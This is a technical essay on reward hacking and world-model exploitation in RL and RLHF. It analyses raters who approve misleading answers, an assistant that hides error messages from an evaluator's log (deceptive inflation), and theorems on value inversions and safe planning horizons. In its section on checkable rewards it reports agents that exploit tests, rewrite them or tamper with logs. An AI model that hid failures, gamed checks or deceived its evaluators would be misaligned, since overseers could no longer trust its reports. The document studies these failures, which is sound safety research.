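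Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version of the re-analysis, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They added that many companies cut off long inputs during training. This defence is only partly convincing, because the human evaluators had the passage on screen and three minutes to search it. The reward model therefore had less information than the people it stood for, and some of what looked like human weakness was an unusually large fitting gap.

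However, the re-analysis doesn't overturn the human results. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they reran only one of the three training set-ups. In the programming set-up, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The original study still shows that capable people with the evidence in front of them can approve most of the wrong answers they see, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such answers.

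Haste is only one cause of the judgment gap. Psychologists have found that when people choose one of two options and are secretly given the other, they often miss the swap and explain why they preferred the option they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) examines this effect, called choice blindness, in the human and AI feedback used for training. Raters may also prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that corrects them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) attributes chatbots' habit of telling users what they want to hear partly to the training method.

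The obvious remedy is to help evaluators, for example with an AI that criticizes the answer or two AIs that argue opposite sides. Wen and colleagues noted that few tests of such help had used subtle, misleading errors, the kind that matters most here. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) supports using debate in training when an AI judge replaces the human one, but people may not benefit as much. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that with an AI judge, the reward inherits the judge's blind spots, which a policy can learn to exploit.

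### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Extra time doesn't help evaluators who can't see the relevant evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an AI assistant that installs software on a user's computer. The evaluator sees only a log of the results, and the assistant can redirect error messages so they never reach the log.

Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a working one is worth 6 to the user. A failure with an error message is worth −4. A failure without one is worth −5, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. If the assistant leaves the messages alone, its average return is

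0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1

If it hides them, the average return falls to

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5

An evaluator who sees an empty log does not know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the program, which would be worth 0. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability of p, the empty log looks like a return of −5p, and hiding errors appears to earn

0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5p) = 3 − 2.5p

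This is more than 1 whenever p is below 0.8, so even an evaluator who thinks an empty log has a 70% chance of concealing a failure will reward the concealment.

Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. Let J be a policy's true average return and J_obs the return it appears to earn, judging by what the evaluator can see. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the return, counting 0 when there is no overestimate, and let E⁻ be the same for underestimates. Then

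J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best has a higher J_obs but a lower J. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be larger, so it has a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation (E⁺) deceptive inflation, and they call a reduction in underestimation (E⁻) that comes with a lower J overjustification.

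In Daniel Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, illustrates both with a child who has to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see the work, even though they would rather watch television. Filan suggests that some overjustification might be worthwhile, because developers who are worried about their system's mistakes want to know what it is doing. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive, since both behaviors can arise through trial and error when training rewards whatever looks good.

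The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a log that depends only on what happened, and evaluators who usually prefer whatever looks better to them. Under these assumptions the reward model learns the evaluators' judgments perfectly, so the fitting gap is zero and the failure is due entirely to the judgment gap.

Lang and colleagues show that the training process can sometimes correct for what evaluators can't see, if the developers know what evaluators believe when they see each log. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that took these beliefs into account found it in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not contain enough information to identify the best policy.

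In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not error-hiding was switched on. If evaluators think there is a 10% chance that it was on, their feedback depends only on a weighted average, 0.9 times the value of a normal success plus 0.1 times the value of a success with hiding on. Lowering the first value by 1 and raising the second by 9 leaves this average unchanged, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the true values from the altered ones. But a policy trained on the altered values will hide errors. If evaluators could see everything, their comparisons would determine every return up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

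A dynamics model's input can lack the point of contact because the gripper's fingers hide it, but the log records a moment later whether the grasp held. The evaluator's log doesn't record whether the software works unless someone tries to use it.

### Why behaviour does not reveal goals

A system could infer what people want by watching what they do, instead of asking them to rate outcomes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this leaves an ambiguity that no amount of observation can remove.

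People don't always act in their own interest, so anyone inferring a person's goal from behaviour must also assume something about how that person turns goals into actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. For example, a man who walks to the bakery every morning might want bread and plan sensibly. He might instead want to avoid bread but always pick the worst way to do so, or he might want nothing and walk there regardless. All three explanations predict the same behaviour.

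A planner p takes a reward function R and produces a policy, π = p(R). For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. So knowing exactly what a person would do in every situation does not rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when too many fit, doesn't work here. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the second account of the man and the bakery, adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The account in which he wants nothing may even be shorter than the true one, since a realistic list of human biases is long. Their argument is partly informal, because the length of a description depends on the programming language, but the conclusion seems hard to avoid with any ordinary language.

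RLHF gets around the problem by assuming a planner. The usual model says that a rater picks response A over response B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the values of the responses to the rater and β, which is positive, describes how consistently the rater chooses the better one. This treats human error as random noise, but many human errors are systematic. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. They may value the extra detail, or length may simply impress them. Ordinary reward-model training makes the first assumption, and a developer who subtracts the effect of length makes the second. The comparisons fit both.

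A log of next states records the world's response directly, with no planner whose rationality has to be modelled. For example, it might record that a robot pushed against a wall 50 times and stayed where it was each time. Dynamics data can still be ambiguous, since a log from one room fits many different models of the room next door, but the robot can resolve this by driving in. Two dynamics models may even agree on every observation the robot could ever make. If the reward depends only on those observations, both models predict the same return for every policy, so it makes no difference which is true. In contrast, two explanations of human behaviour can agree on everything a person would ever do and still recommend opposite actions.

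Nobody believes that the man is trying to avoid bread. People infer each other's goals all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann take their frequent agreement about those goals as a sign that they share assumptions about what people want and what mistakes they make. A developer can build such assumptions into a reward model. But the data can't confirm them, so a reward model that predicts every human choice correctly may still be wrong about what people value.

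### Does reality "hit back" at wrong goals?

Yudkowsky generalizes this difference in *AGI Ruin*. When a system has a wrong belief, he writes, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions", and training corrects whatever produced them. He thinks questions about the environment have something like a single answer, so ordinary training pushes a system towards it. But two systems with different goals can behave identically in every training case and differently afterwards, without either having made a wrong prediction.

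He adds that a reward signal from people is not a reliable ground truth, because a system can also earn high rewards by deceiving or replacing those people.

Critics reply that training corrects errors in whatever the loss function covers. If half of the training examples penalize lying, it corrects the network for lying just as it does for getting facts wrong. The corrections also become finer as training continues. For example, a chatbot that has learned never to lie will be corrected in cases where people think a lie is justified. Defenders of Yudkowsky's argument answer that the world itself doesn't correct a system's values in this way. A system that understands half of physics will keep failing at practical tasks until it learns more, but one that has acquired half of human values can be just as successful without the other half.

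The critics are right about the fitting gap for reward models. A reward model is a predictor, and new human judgments correct it just as new logged states correct a dynamics model. Correction isn't automatic for dynamics models either, since the phantom shortcut in case A remains until a robot drives into the wall.

Training does not fix a reward model's errors when human evaluators make the same errors. If evaluators approve 70% of a set of wrong answers, training penalizes the reward model for rejecting them. Collecting more data is enough to correct a dynamics model, but correcting a reward model also requires making sure that the people providing the data can recognize a bad answer.

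Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more optimistic and has replied that human values may be fairly easy to learn. Language models learn a lot about what people value from ordinary text, and judging an outcome is often easier than bringing it about. The usual response is that a system can know what people value without caring about it. This is a reasonable worry about the policy, and Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about the goals a trained system ends up with, but it matters much less for a reward model, which only has to predict what is good. Still, a reward model that is right about nearly everything can fail because the policy searches for the exceptions, as the optimizer did among the ten routes.

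### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace both the reward model and the hurried rater. It can run unit tests on code, compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or check a formal proof. Training against such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It avoids the error that comes from fitting a network to raters' judgments, but what the program checks may still differ from what people want.

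That difference is smallest for formal proofs. The checker examines every step, so unless it has a bug, a proof that passes is valid. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For mathematics problems with a known answer, the program usually checks only the final result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that this lets a model guess the answer and make up the reasoning.

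Unit tests check only the inputs that someone thought to include. If a wrong program has an independent 80% chance of passing each test, it has a 64% chance of passing two tests but only a 0.05% chance of passing all 34. More tests therefore help a great deal against ordinary mistakes, but they help less against a policy trained on those same tests, because training favours programs that pass them for any reason, including code written for just those inputs. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the reward was fully checkable, since each program either passed the two tests or did not, but the policy learned to pass them without solving more problems.

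Larger models also exploit checkable rewards. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) cite a report by the evaluation organization METR on leading models that exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of completing the task. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that these examples come from particular tasks and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes AI agents that rewrite the tests or tamper with the logs.

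These cases need different remedies. When the policy writes code that passes weak tests, developers can add tests and keep some of them out of training. When the policy can change the tests, adding more won't help, and developers have to run the checker somewhere the policy can't reach. The log of next states would need the same protection if a policy could edit it, but a policy that stacks blocks with a robot arm usually can't.

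### Judging after the consequences

Most tasks have no program that can check the answer, but many have consequences that people can judge later. Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant whether a laptop has a particular port. The assistant says yes, and the customer gives the answer a high rating. The laptop arrives without the port. The customer would now give the answer a low rating, even though their preferences haven't changed, because they had wrongly believed the laptop had the port.

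A rating given on the spot therefore depends on two things, what the person expects to happen and how much they would like it:

rating = Σ (probability the person gives to an outcome) × (value of that outcome to the person)

Say the customer values the laptop at 10 if it has the port and −2 if it doesn't, and the assistant's answer makes them 90% sure that it does. Their rating is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8. After delivery, they find that the port is missing and the rating drops to −2. The error of 10.8 comes entirely from their forecast, not their values. It is closer to a dynamics error, made by a person instead of a network, although an engineer looking only at the reward model would have called it a reward error. The evaluator with the empty log made the same kind of mistake about something that had already happened.

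Observation can correct this part of the judgment gap, much as it can correct an error in a dynamics model. An engineer can estimate the size of this part by asking the same people to rate the same answers twice, immediately and then after seeing the results. If the average rating falls sharply, the immediate ratings were too optimistic, and a reward model trained on them will favour answers that raise false hopes.

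Waiting has drawbacks, because the results of career advice may take years to appear and some harms never become visible to the person giving the rating. A single outcome can also make good advice look bad. If a treatment helps 90% of patients, the other 10% may give the doctor who recommended it a low rating. Averaging over many cases corrects for this bad luck, provided dissatisfied patients are no more likely to respond than the others.

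*RLHS* (2025) avoids the wait by showing evaluators a plausible simulated outcome of the AI's advice before they rate the advice. The policy then trains on those ratings. In a study with human users, assistants trained this way helped people reach their goals better than assistants trained with ordinary RLHF. The paper's theoretical analysis suggests that the method can help even if the AI simulates the outcomes itself, because evaluators no longer have to rely on a forecast that the AI's answer may have distorted.

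But the simulator is a dynamics model, and it can be wrong. If it shows a laptop with the port when the real one has none, even a careful evaluator will rate the false answer highly. A policy trained on such ratings can exploit the simulator's errors, as the robot exploited the phantom shortcut. The engineer can look for these errors by comparing simulated deliveries with real ones, which only requires someone to check whether the laptop has the port.

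## Deciding whether a theorem about one failure applies to the other

An engineer who has measured a model's error may want a theorem on whether that error can mislead training. Several such theorems exist for rewards, but they may not hold when restated for dynamics models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* examines two of them, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022). One still holds but needs a new proof, and the other fails.

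### Value inversions

Take two policies and two ways of computing their returns. If one way ranks the first policy strictly higher and the other way ranks the second strictly higher, the result is a value inversion. Two reward functions are hackable if they produce a value inversion in the same environment. Two transition models, T and T′, are exploitable if they produce one with the same reward, which means that there are policies π and π′ with

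J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Both maze cases fit. In case A, the real 7-step route has a return of 0.53 under both the true and the learned dynamics, while the phantom shortcut has a return of 0 under the true dynamics and 0.81 under the learned dynamics. In case B, the true and learned rewards give the same returns, with the route to the polished panel in place of the phantom shortcut.

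Whether an inversion exists depends on which policies are compared. Two models are equivalent on a set of policies if they rank all of them alike. A model is trivial on the set if it gives every policy the same return. An inversion can't occur in either case, so the theorems are about pairs of models that are non-trivial and non-equivalent.

### Two differences between rewards and transition probabilities

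A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. Its return is

J = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Changing the reward function leaves the dynamics unchanged, so each policy's return is linear in the reward. Averaging two reward functions gives every policy the average of its returns under the two.

Visit counts change nonlinearly with the dynamics. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends on a charging pad, and after each step it stays on the pad with probability p or slides off for good. Its expected return is 1/(1 − γp), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 when p = 0 and 10 when p = 1. At p = 0.5 it is about 1.8, whereas a linear relationship would give 5.5.

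The second difference is that any list of numbers can be a reward function, whereas transition probabilities can't be negative and must add up to 1. An engineer can add two reward functions, rescale one, or multiply one by −1, which reverses every ranking, and the result is still a reward function. Transition probabilities are confined to a shape called a simplex (a triangle when there are three possible next states), so multiplying them by −1 doesn't give valid probabilities.

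A proof that relies on either property of rewards may fail for dynamics. A good test case is *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in which Karwowski, Bai and colleagues treat the visit counts of all policies as points in a fixed geometric shape and a reward function as a direction through it. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy (the reward that the policy trains on) is at most θ, they can prove that training should stop once the gain in proxy return per unit of movement through the shape falls below a threshold proportional to sin θ. In small simulated environments, this rule prevented every fall in true return, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

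In case A, the reward rule is correct, so θ and the threshold are both 0. The stopping rule therefore lets training continue until the optimizer reaches the phantom shortcut. The theorem is still true, but it assumes that the optimizer uses the real visit counts, which the model gets wrong in case A.

### Large policy sets always contain inversions

Skalse and colleagues illustrate their results with a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms. Cleaning each room has a true value of 1, but the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. This proxy produces no inversion, because it never ranks one of the robot's eight possible plans above a plan with a higher true value. If the proxy also gives 0 for the bedroom, it produces an inversion, because it ranks cleaning only the attic (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value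 2).

The first proxy is safe only if the robot never acts at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing, so its return is 0.9 under both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy always cleans the kitchen, for a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. These policies form an inversion because the first has the higher proxy return and the second has the higher true return.

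Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this. If a policy set contains an open subset, every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent reward functions is hackable on it. A set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every policy that sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities can produce, in any combination of states. The set of all policies and the set of nearly deterministic policies both qualify. So does the set of policies whose return is within some fixed distance of the best, which means an engineer can't avoid inversions by considering only policies that score well.

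The proof depends on return being linear in visit counts, which means that policies with equal return under a given reward lie on a flat surface in the space of visit counts. Two reward functions give two such surfaces through the same policy. If the surfaces cross, some nearby policy is better under one reward and worse under the other, which is an inversion. If they coincide around that policy, linearity makes them coincide everywhere, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

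With two transition models, the same policy has two sets of visit counts, so there is no shared space in which to compare flat surfaces. Part of the original argument still works for a policy with memory, which can flip a coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. Its return is the average of the plans' returns under any reward and any dynamics. But a policy without memory has to flip a new coin at every step, so in a hallway it would wander back and forth instead of walking steadily left or right, and its return need not be the average.

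The new proof therefore compares returns directly as functions of the action probabilities. These functions are rational (ratios of two polynomials) rather than linear. For example, if the robot on the charging pad chooses to stay with probability q and that choice always works, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9q).

The next step is to compare gradients, which show how each return responds to small changes in the policy. Suppose a small increase in one action probability, x, adds 2 units to the predicted return and 1 to the real return, while the same increase in another, y, adds 1 to the predicted return and 2 to the real return. Either increase alone raises both returns. But raising x and lowering y by that amount adds 1 unit to the predicted return and takes 1 from the real return, so the policies before and after this change form an inversion.

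Such a combination exists wherever the two gradients are non-zero and point in different directions. To avoid an inversion, the gradients must point the same way throughout the open subset. A rational function's behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere, so the agreement extends to all policies and the two models must be equivalent. The argument holds whether the returns differ because of the reward or the dynamics, so it proves the result for both, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem becomes a special case.

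This theorem doesn't directly cover every neural network. A network with fewer parameters than there are independent action probabilities can't adjust each probability separately, so the policies it can represent contain no open subset. Comparing gradients is still useful here, because an inversion exists if any change to the parameters raises the predicted return and lowers the real one.

### Finite sets of policies

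Engineers often choose from a short list of policies, such as the versions saved during training. Skalse and colleagues' second theorem is encouraging for rewards in this setting. As originally stated, it guarantees that for any reward function and any finite set of policies, some second reward function is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. This condition always fails when there are only two policies. A second reward then ranks them in the same order as the first, reverses the order or makes them tie, and none of these meets all three requirements.

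The cleaning robot illustrates the proof. The true reward is 1 per room, and we gradually lower the reward for the kitchen. No strict ranking reverses before it reaches 0. At 0, cleaning only the attic ties with cleaning the attic and kitchen, which gives the safe proxy from before. Below 0, the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic higher, which is an inversion. In general, the proof moves gradually from a reward R to −R. Since −R reverses every strict ranking, a tie must occur along the way, and the proof stops at the first one.

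No transition model has a negative, so this proof fails for dynamics. A counterexample in the 2026 paper shows that the result fails too. Picture two rooms, each with a red and a blue button. Red pays 1 in the left room, blue pays 1 in the right room, and the other presses pay nothing. The robot starts in either room with equal probability, and after each press the dynamics determine which room it is in next. Consider three policies, with γ = 0.9:

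| Policy | In the left room | In the right room | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | Red | Blue | 10 under any dynamics |
| Always red | Red | Red | 0.5 to 9.5, depending on the dynamics |
| Always wrong | Blue | Red | 0 under any dynamics |

The always-red policy is right on its first press half the time and wrong half the time, so its return can never reach 0 or 10. Every transition model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order. All pairs of models are equivalent, so the non-equivalent, unexploitable pair that the theorem would guarantee does not exist.

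The paper introduces this result by saying that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets", but the example doesn't support that, because no exploitation is possible in it. A dynamics model could predict a return of 9.5 for the always-red policy when the true return is 0.5, and an engineer who used the model to choose among the three policies would still pick the best one.

Some of the original argument also applies to dynamics. Any mixture of two transition models is a valid transition model. If some model inverts a pair of policies on a finite list, an engineer can move gradually from the true dynamics towards that model and stop at the first tie. The result is an imperfect model that inverts nothing, and it is non-trivial unless all the policies tie at once. However, there is no guarantee that a model that inverts a pair exists. The paper leaves open exactly which tasks and finite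 policy sets allow a non-equivalent, unexploitable pair.

The number of inversions a trained model produces on a real list has to be measured. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) compared 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a two-legged walker. The rank correlations between predicted and real returns were 0.96 and 0.80, so the model inverted roughly 2% of the 990 pairs on the first task and 10% on the second. Some of these inversions may be noise, because the real returns came from only 50 episodes per policy. Ariq and Ahmad then trained ten of the policies on each task further inside the frozen model, and the inversion rates were 30% and 20%. A model can therefore be fairly safe for ranking a short list of policies but less safe for training them.

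### Rewriting exploitation as hacking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also proves that every case of exploitation has a matching case of hacking. Suppose π is really better, but π′ looks better under the learned dynamics. Using visit counts from the true dynamics, define a second reward function as

R′ = F(π′) − F(π)

R′ gives positive reward for whatever π′ actually does more often than π, and negative reward for whatever it does less often. Under R′, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences in their visit counts, which is positive. The original reward R ranks the two policies in the opposite order, so the pair R and R′ is hackable.

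In case A, R′ would reward the robot for pushing against the wall and penalize it for following the real route. No one would train a policy on it. R′ also contains no information about the dynamics model's error, because the formula uses only real visit counts. The learned model only picks out the two policies, so two models with completely different errors would give the same R′ if they reversed the ranking of the same pair. Even −R would have worked in place of R′, since it reverses every strict ranking.

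A more useful translation would turn the dynamics error into a reward error that reproduces the model's predictions, which is possible for one policy at a time. Ariq and Ahmad use an identity in which the gap between real and predicted return is a sum of one-step errors, each weighted by how often the policy encounters it in the real environment. In case A, the robot reaches the wall after one step. The model predicts a value of 1 if the robot is behind the wall and 0.9 if it is still in front, so each real push has an error of 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09. The robot pushes at every step from the second onwards, for a discounted count of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A reward of 0.09 per push in the real maze would therefore give a return of 0.81, which equals the model's prediction.

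But that reward is right only for this policy. Another policy might also drive to the wall and push, but turn away from the goal if it got through. The model predicts a return of 0 for this second policy. In the real maze, both policies stay at the wall forever, so their visit counts are identical. Any reward function must therefore give them the same return, and none can give 0.81 to the first and 0 to the second.

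The proof that exploitation implies hacking doesn't justify using remedies for hacking to fix exploitation. In the case of the robot at the wall, the reward rule was already right, so human judgments could only confirm it. *RENEW* (2026) proposes using preferences to repair exploitation of dynamics models. That might work if the preferences contain information about what actually happens next, but the proof is not evidence that it will.

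The reverse translation is sometimes impossible even in theory. Suppose R gives a reward of 1 for action 1, R′ gives a reward of 1 for action 2, and the only two policies are to always take action 1 and to always take action 2. With γ = 0.9, the policies' returns are 10 and 0 under R, and 0 and 10 under R′, so the rewards are hackable. But neither the policies nor the rewards depend on the state, so the dynamics don't affect any return, and no pair of transition models is exploitable.

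This second counterexample is also narrow. If the list included a policy that took action 1 only in certain states, that policy's return would depend on how often the dynamics led it to those states. A chatbot that answers a single prompt is a more realistic example of a case with no dynamics to exploit.

### What an inversion means in practice

Two models are hackable or exploitable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if the difference is tiny and training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", and it also counts harmless inversions. For example, a dishwashing robot's proxy would give a low score to a policy that solved climate change instead of washing the dishes, but training the robot to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy.

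Karwowski and colleagues measured how often optimization causes harm in small environments with randomly generated rewards. The first theorem implies that practically all of their imperfect proxies were hackable on the set of all policies. Yet only 19.3% of their experiments showed the true return rising and then falling as optimization increased.

A less strict definition makes positive guarantees easier to prove. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as reward hacking only if its true return is lower than that of a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to prove that its repaired reward functions are not hackable. The comparison with a base policy makes just as much sense for a dynamics model, but the definition also requires the proxy reward to correlate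 with the true one. A version for dynamics models would need some equivalent condition on the dynamics.

The theorems by Skalse and colleagues and in the 2026 paper also assume finitely many states and actions, and a policy that sees the whole state. These assumptions suit chatbots better than robots. A chatbot with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many possible texts, and it sees all of the text so far. A robot's position varies continuously, and its cameras miss part of the scene. The 2026 paper leaves continuous and partly hidden states to future work. It notes that solving the continuous case may also solve the partly hidden one, because the probabilities of the possible hidden states can serve as a continuous state.

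The size of an inversion matters more to most engineers than its existence, and one-step accuracy is a poor guide to that size. Total variation distance, a standard measure of model error, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that an arbitrarily small distance can reverse a ranking of actions, and that a model with the maximum distance of 1 can still predict every policy's return exactly.

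*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* addresses this with a definition that ignores small inversions. Two models are ε-exploitable only if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Models that are closer together can have larger inversions. In a three-state example with returns of at most 10, the largest inversion was 0.66 for two models at a distance of 0.81, but 4.35 for two models at a distance of 0.64. Unlike the original definition, this one allows a positive guarantee for dynamics models, because for any ε, a short enough effective horizon rules out inversions larger than ε.

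## Estimating how errors grow with the horizon and with optimization

How short that horizon has to be depends on how quickly a model's errors add up. Small errors in a dynamics model can add up much faster over an episode than equally small errors in a reward model. But a reward model's errors also grow as training moves the policy away from where it started, even when the policy acts only once.

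### Growth with the horizon

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, so that no return can exceed the effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ). If the reward model is never off by more than e at any step, the predicted return is off by at most

e + γe + γ²e + … = e × h

Now suppose the rewards are right but the dynamics model is off by up to δ in total variation distance, whatever the state and action. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that the predicted return is then off by at most

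h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

With e and δ both at 0.01, the limits are:

| Effective horizon (also the maximum return) | Reward error | Transition error | Transition error, older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 909 | 9,990 |

A 1% reward error never reduces the return by more than 1% of the maximum. A 1% transition error can reduce it by 8% of the maximum at a horizon of 10 and by half the maximum at a horizon of 100. The pattern is similar in tasks with a fixed length and no discounting, where the reduction over 100 steps is at most 1% of the maximum for the reward error and 36.6% for the transition error.

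Errors grow differently with the horizon because a dynamics model's prediction becomes its next input, while a reward model's score does not. If the dynamics model puts the robot in the wrong place, every later prediction starts from there, whereas a reward model that misjudges one step still gets the correct state at the next.

Lobel and Parr derive their bound by tracking how much probability the model's and the environment's state distributions share. Both start in the same state, and each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of the shared probability, so at least (1 − δ)ᵗ remains after t steps. At δ = 0.01, this is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. Where the distributions no longer overlap, the rewards can differ by up to 1 per step. Summing γᵗ × (1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ) over all steps gives the bound.

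The older bound in the table comes from the original simulation lemma, a standard result on how model errors affect predicted returns. Its usual proof adds another error of δ at every step, even after all the probability is already misplaced. The bound therefore grows with the square of the horizon, as δh(h − 1), and at a horizon of 1,000 it is ten times the largest possible return.

The new bound cannot be improved, because a two-state example reaches it. One such example is the robot on the charging pad, which earns 1 per step until it slides off for good. Suppose it really stays on with probability 0.99 at each step, but the model predicts that it always stays. With γ = 0.99, the predicted return is 100 and the real one is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.3. Lobel and Parr point out that the transition error works like extra discounting, here as if γ were 0.98 instead of 0.99. By comparison,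 a reward model that scores each step on the pad as 1 when the true reward is 0.99 predicts a return of 100 when the real one is 99.

The example depends on the slide being permanent. If the robot could climb back onto the pad at the next step, its real return would be about 99.0, and the transition error would reduce the return by no more than the reward error did. Some mistakes are similarly recoverable, such as a missed grasp that delays the robot by a second or two, while others are permanent, such as knocking a cup off the table and breaking it. An engineer who knows which mistakes the robot can recover from can therefore often expect much less damage than the bound allows.

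Both bounds also use the largest error anywhere, which engineers rarely know because tests on held-out data usually measure the average. At the phantom shortcut, the dynamics model is completely wrong about one wall, so δ = 1, and at the polished panel the reward model has e = 1. The bounds then allow errors of h − 1 and h, which rules out almost nothing. Total variation can also be large when the physical error is small. A deterministic model that places a robot arm a millimetre off already has a distance of 1. The formulas are more useful for comparing how fast the two errors can grow than for certifying a particular model.

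### How far ahead a policy can safely plan

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns Lobel and Parr's bound into a safe horizon. For an inversion larger than ε, the errors in the two policies' predicted returns must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them exceeds ε. If the bound is no larger than ε, no such inversion can exist. Solving for the horizon gives

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

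For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, h = (2 + √400)/2 = 11. Substituting h = 11 into the bound gives 11 − 11/1.1 = 1, which matches ε.

The paper derives this formula only for transition errors. The reward calculation here is separate but uses the same argument. A reward error can't produce an inversion larger than ε as long as e × h ≤ ε, so the safe horizon is ε/e. For ε = 1 and e = 0.01, that is 100 instead of 11. This limit can't be improved either. If the true reward is 0.505 for one action and 0.495 for another, and the reward model swaps the two values, then at a horizon of 100 the two reward functions rank the actions in opposite orders, each by a margin of exactly 1.

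To plan 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance, an engineer would need a transition error δ of about 0.0001, a hundred times smaller than the reward error acceptable at that horizon. For small errors, the safe horizon grows roughly with √(ε/δ), so doubling it requires cutting the transition error to about a quarter, but the reward error only to half.

A fixed tolerance becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because an inversion of 1 is 9% of the maximum return at h = 11 but only 1% at h = 100. An engineer might instead tolerate inversions of up to 10% of the maximum return. Reward errors of up to 0.1 would then not limit the horizon, but a transition error of 0.01 would still limit it to about 12.

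### Where reward errors are the worse ones

The comparison changes when γ = 0, which makes the effective horizon one step. The bound for transition errors is then 0, however bad the dynamics model is. The bound for reward errors is e, and a reward model that scores the wrong button higher still trains the robot to press it. This assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the reward instead depends on the state the button press leads to, the dynamics matter even for a single step.

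Reward errors can also be larger than dynamics errors. If the engineer knows the reward rule and it gives at most 1 per step, a dynamics model cannot predict a return above the horizon h, however wrong its predicted states are. At a horizon of 10, it can overestimate a policy with a real return of 7 by at most 3. This cap comes from the reward rule, so it disappears if the rule has no maximum. For example, if the rule rewards a simulated cheetah for its speed, a model that predicts impossible speeds can predict returns without limit.

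A reward model often has no cap of this kind. The reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) are language models with an extra layer that outputs a single number of any size. Training on comparisons trains the network to score the better of two responses higher, but sets no upper limit for responses unlike those in the training data. In the paper's experiments, the reward model's scores kept rising roughly in proportion to the policy's distance from its starting point. A developer can squeeze the scores into a fixed range, which limits how much the policy can appear to gain but doesn't change which response scores higher. In the robot example, the reflected marker never scored above 1, but the robot still drove to the panel.

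Text generation is the extreme case. Each step only appends words to the existing text, so the transition error δ is exactly 0 and doesn't limit the horizon. The exception is an agent that interacts with web pages or users simulated by a learned model, which reintroduces transition error. When a single written answer receives a single score, the damage depends on how hard the policy optimizes that score, not on the horizon.

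### Growth with distance from the starting policy

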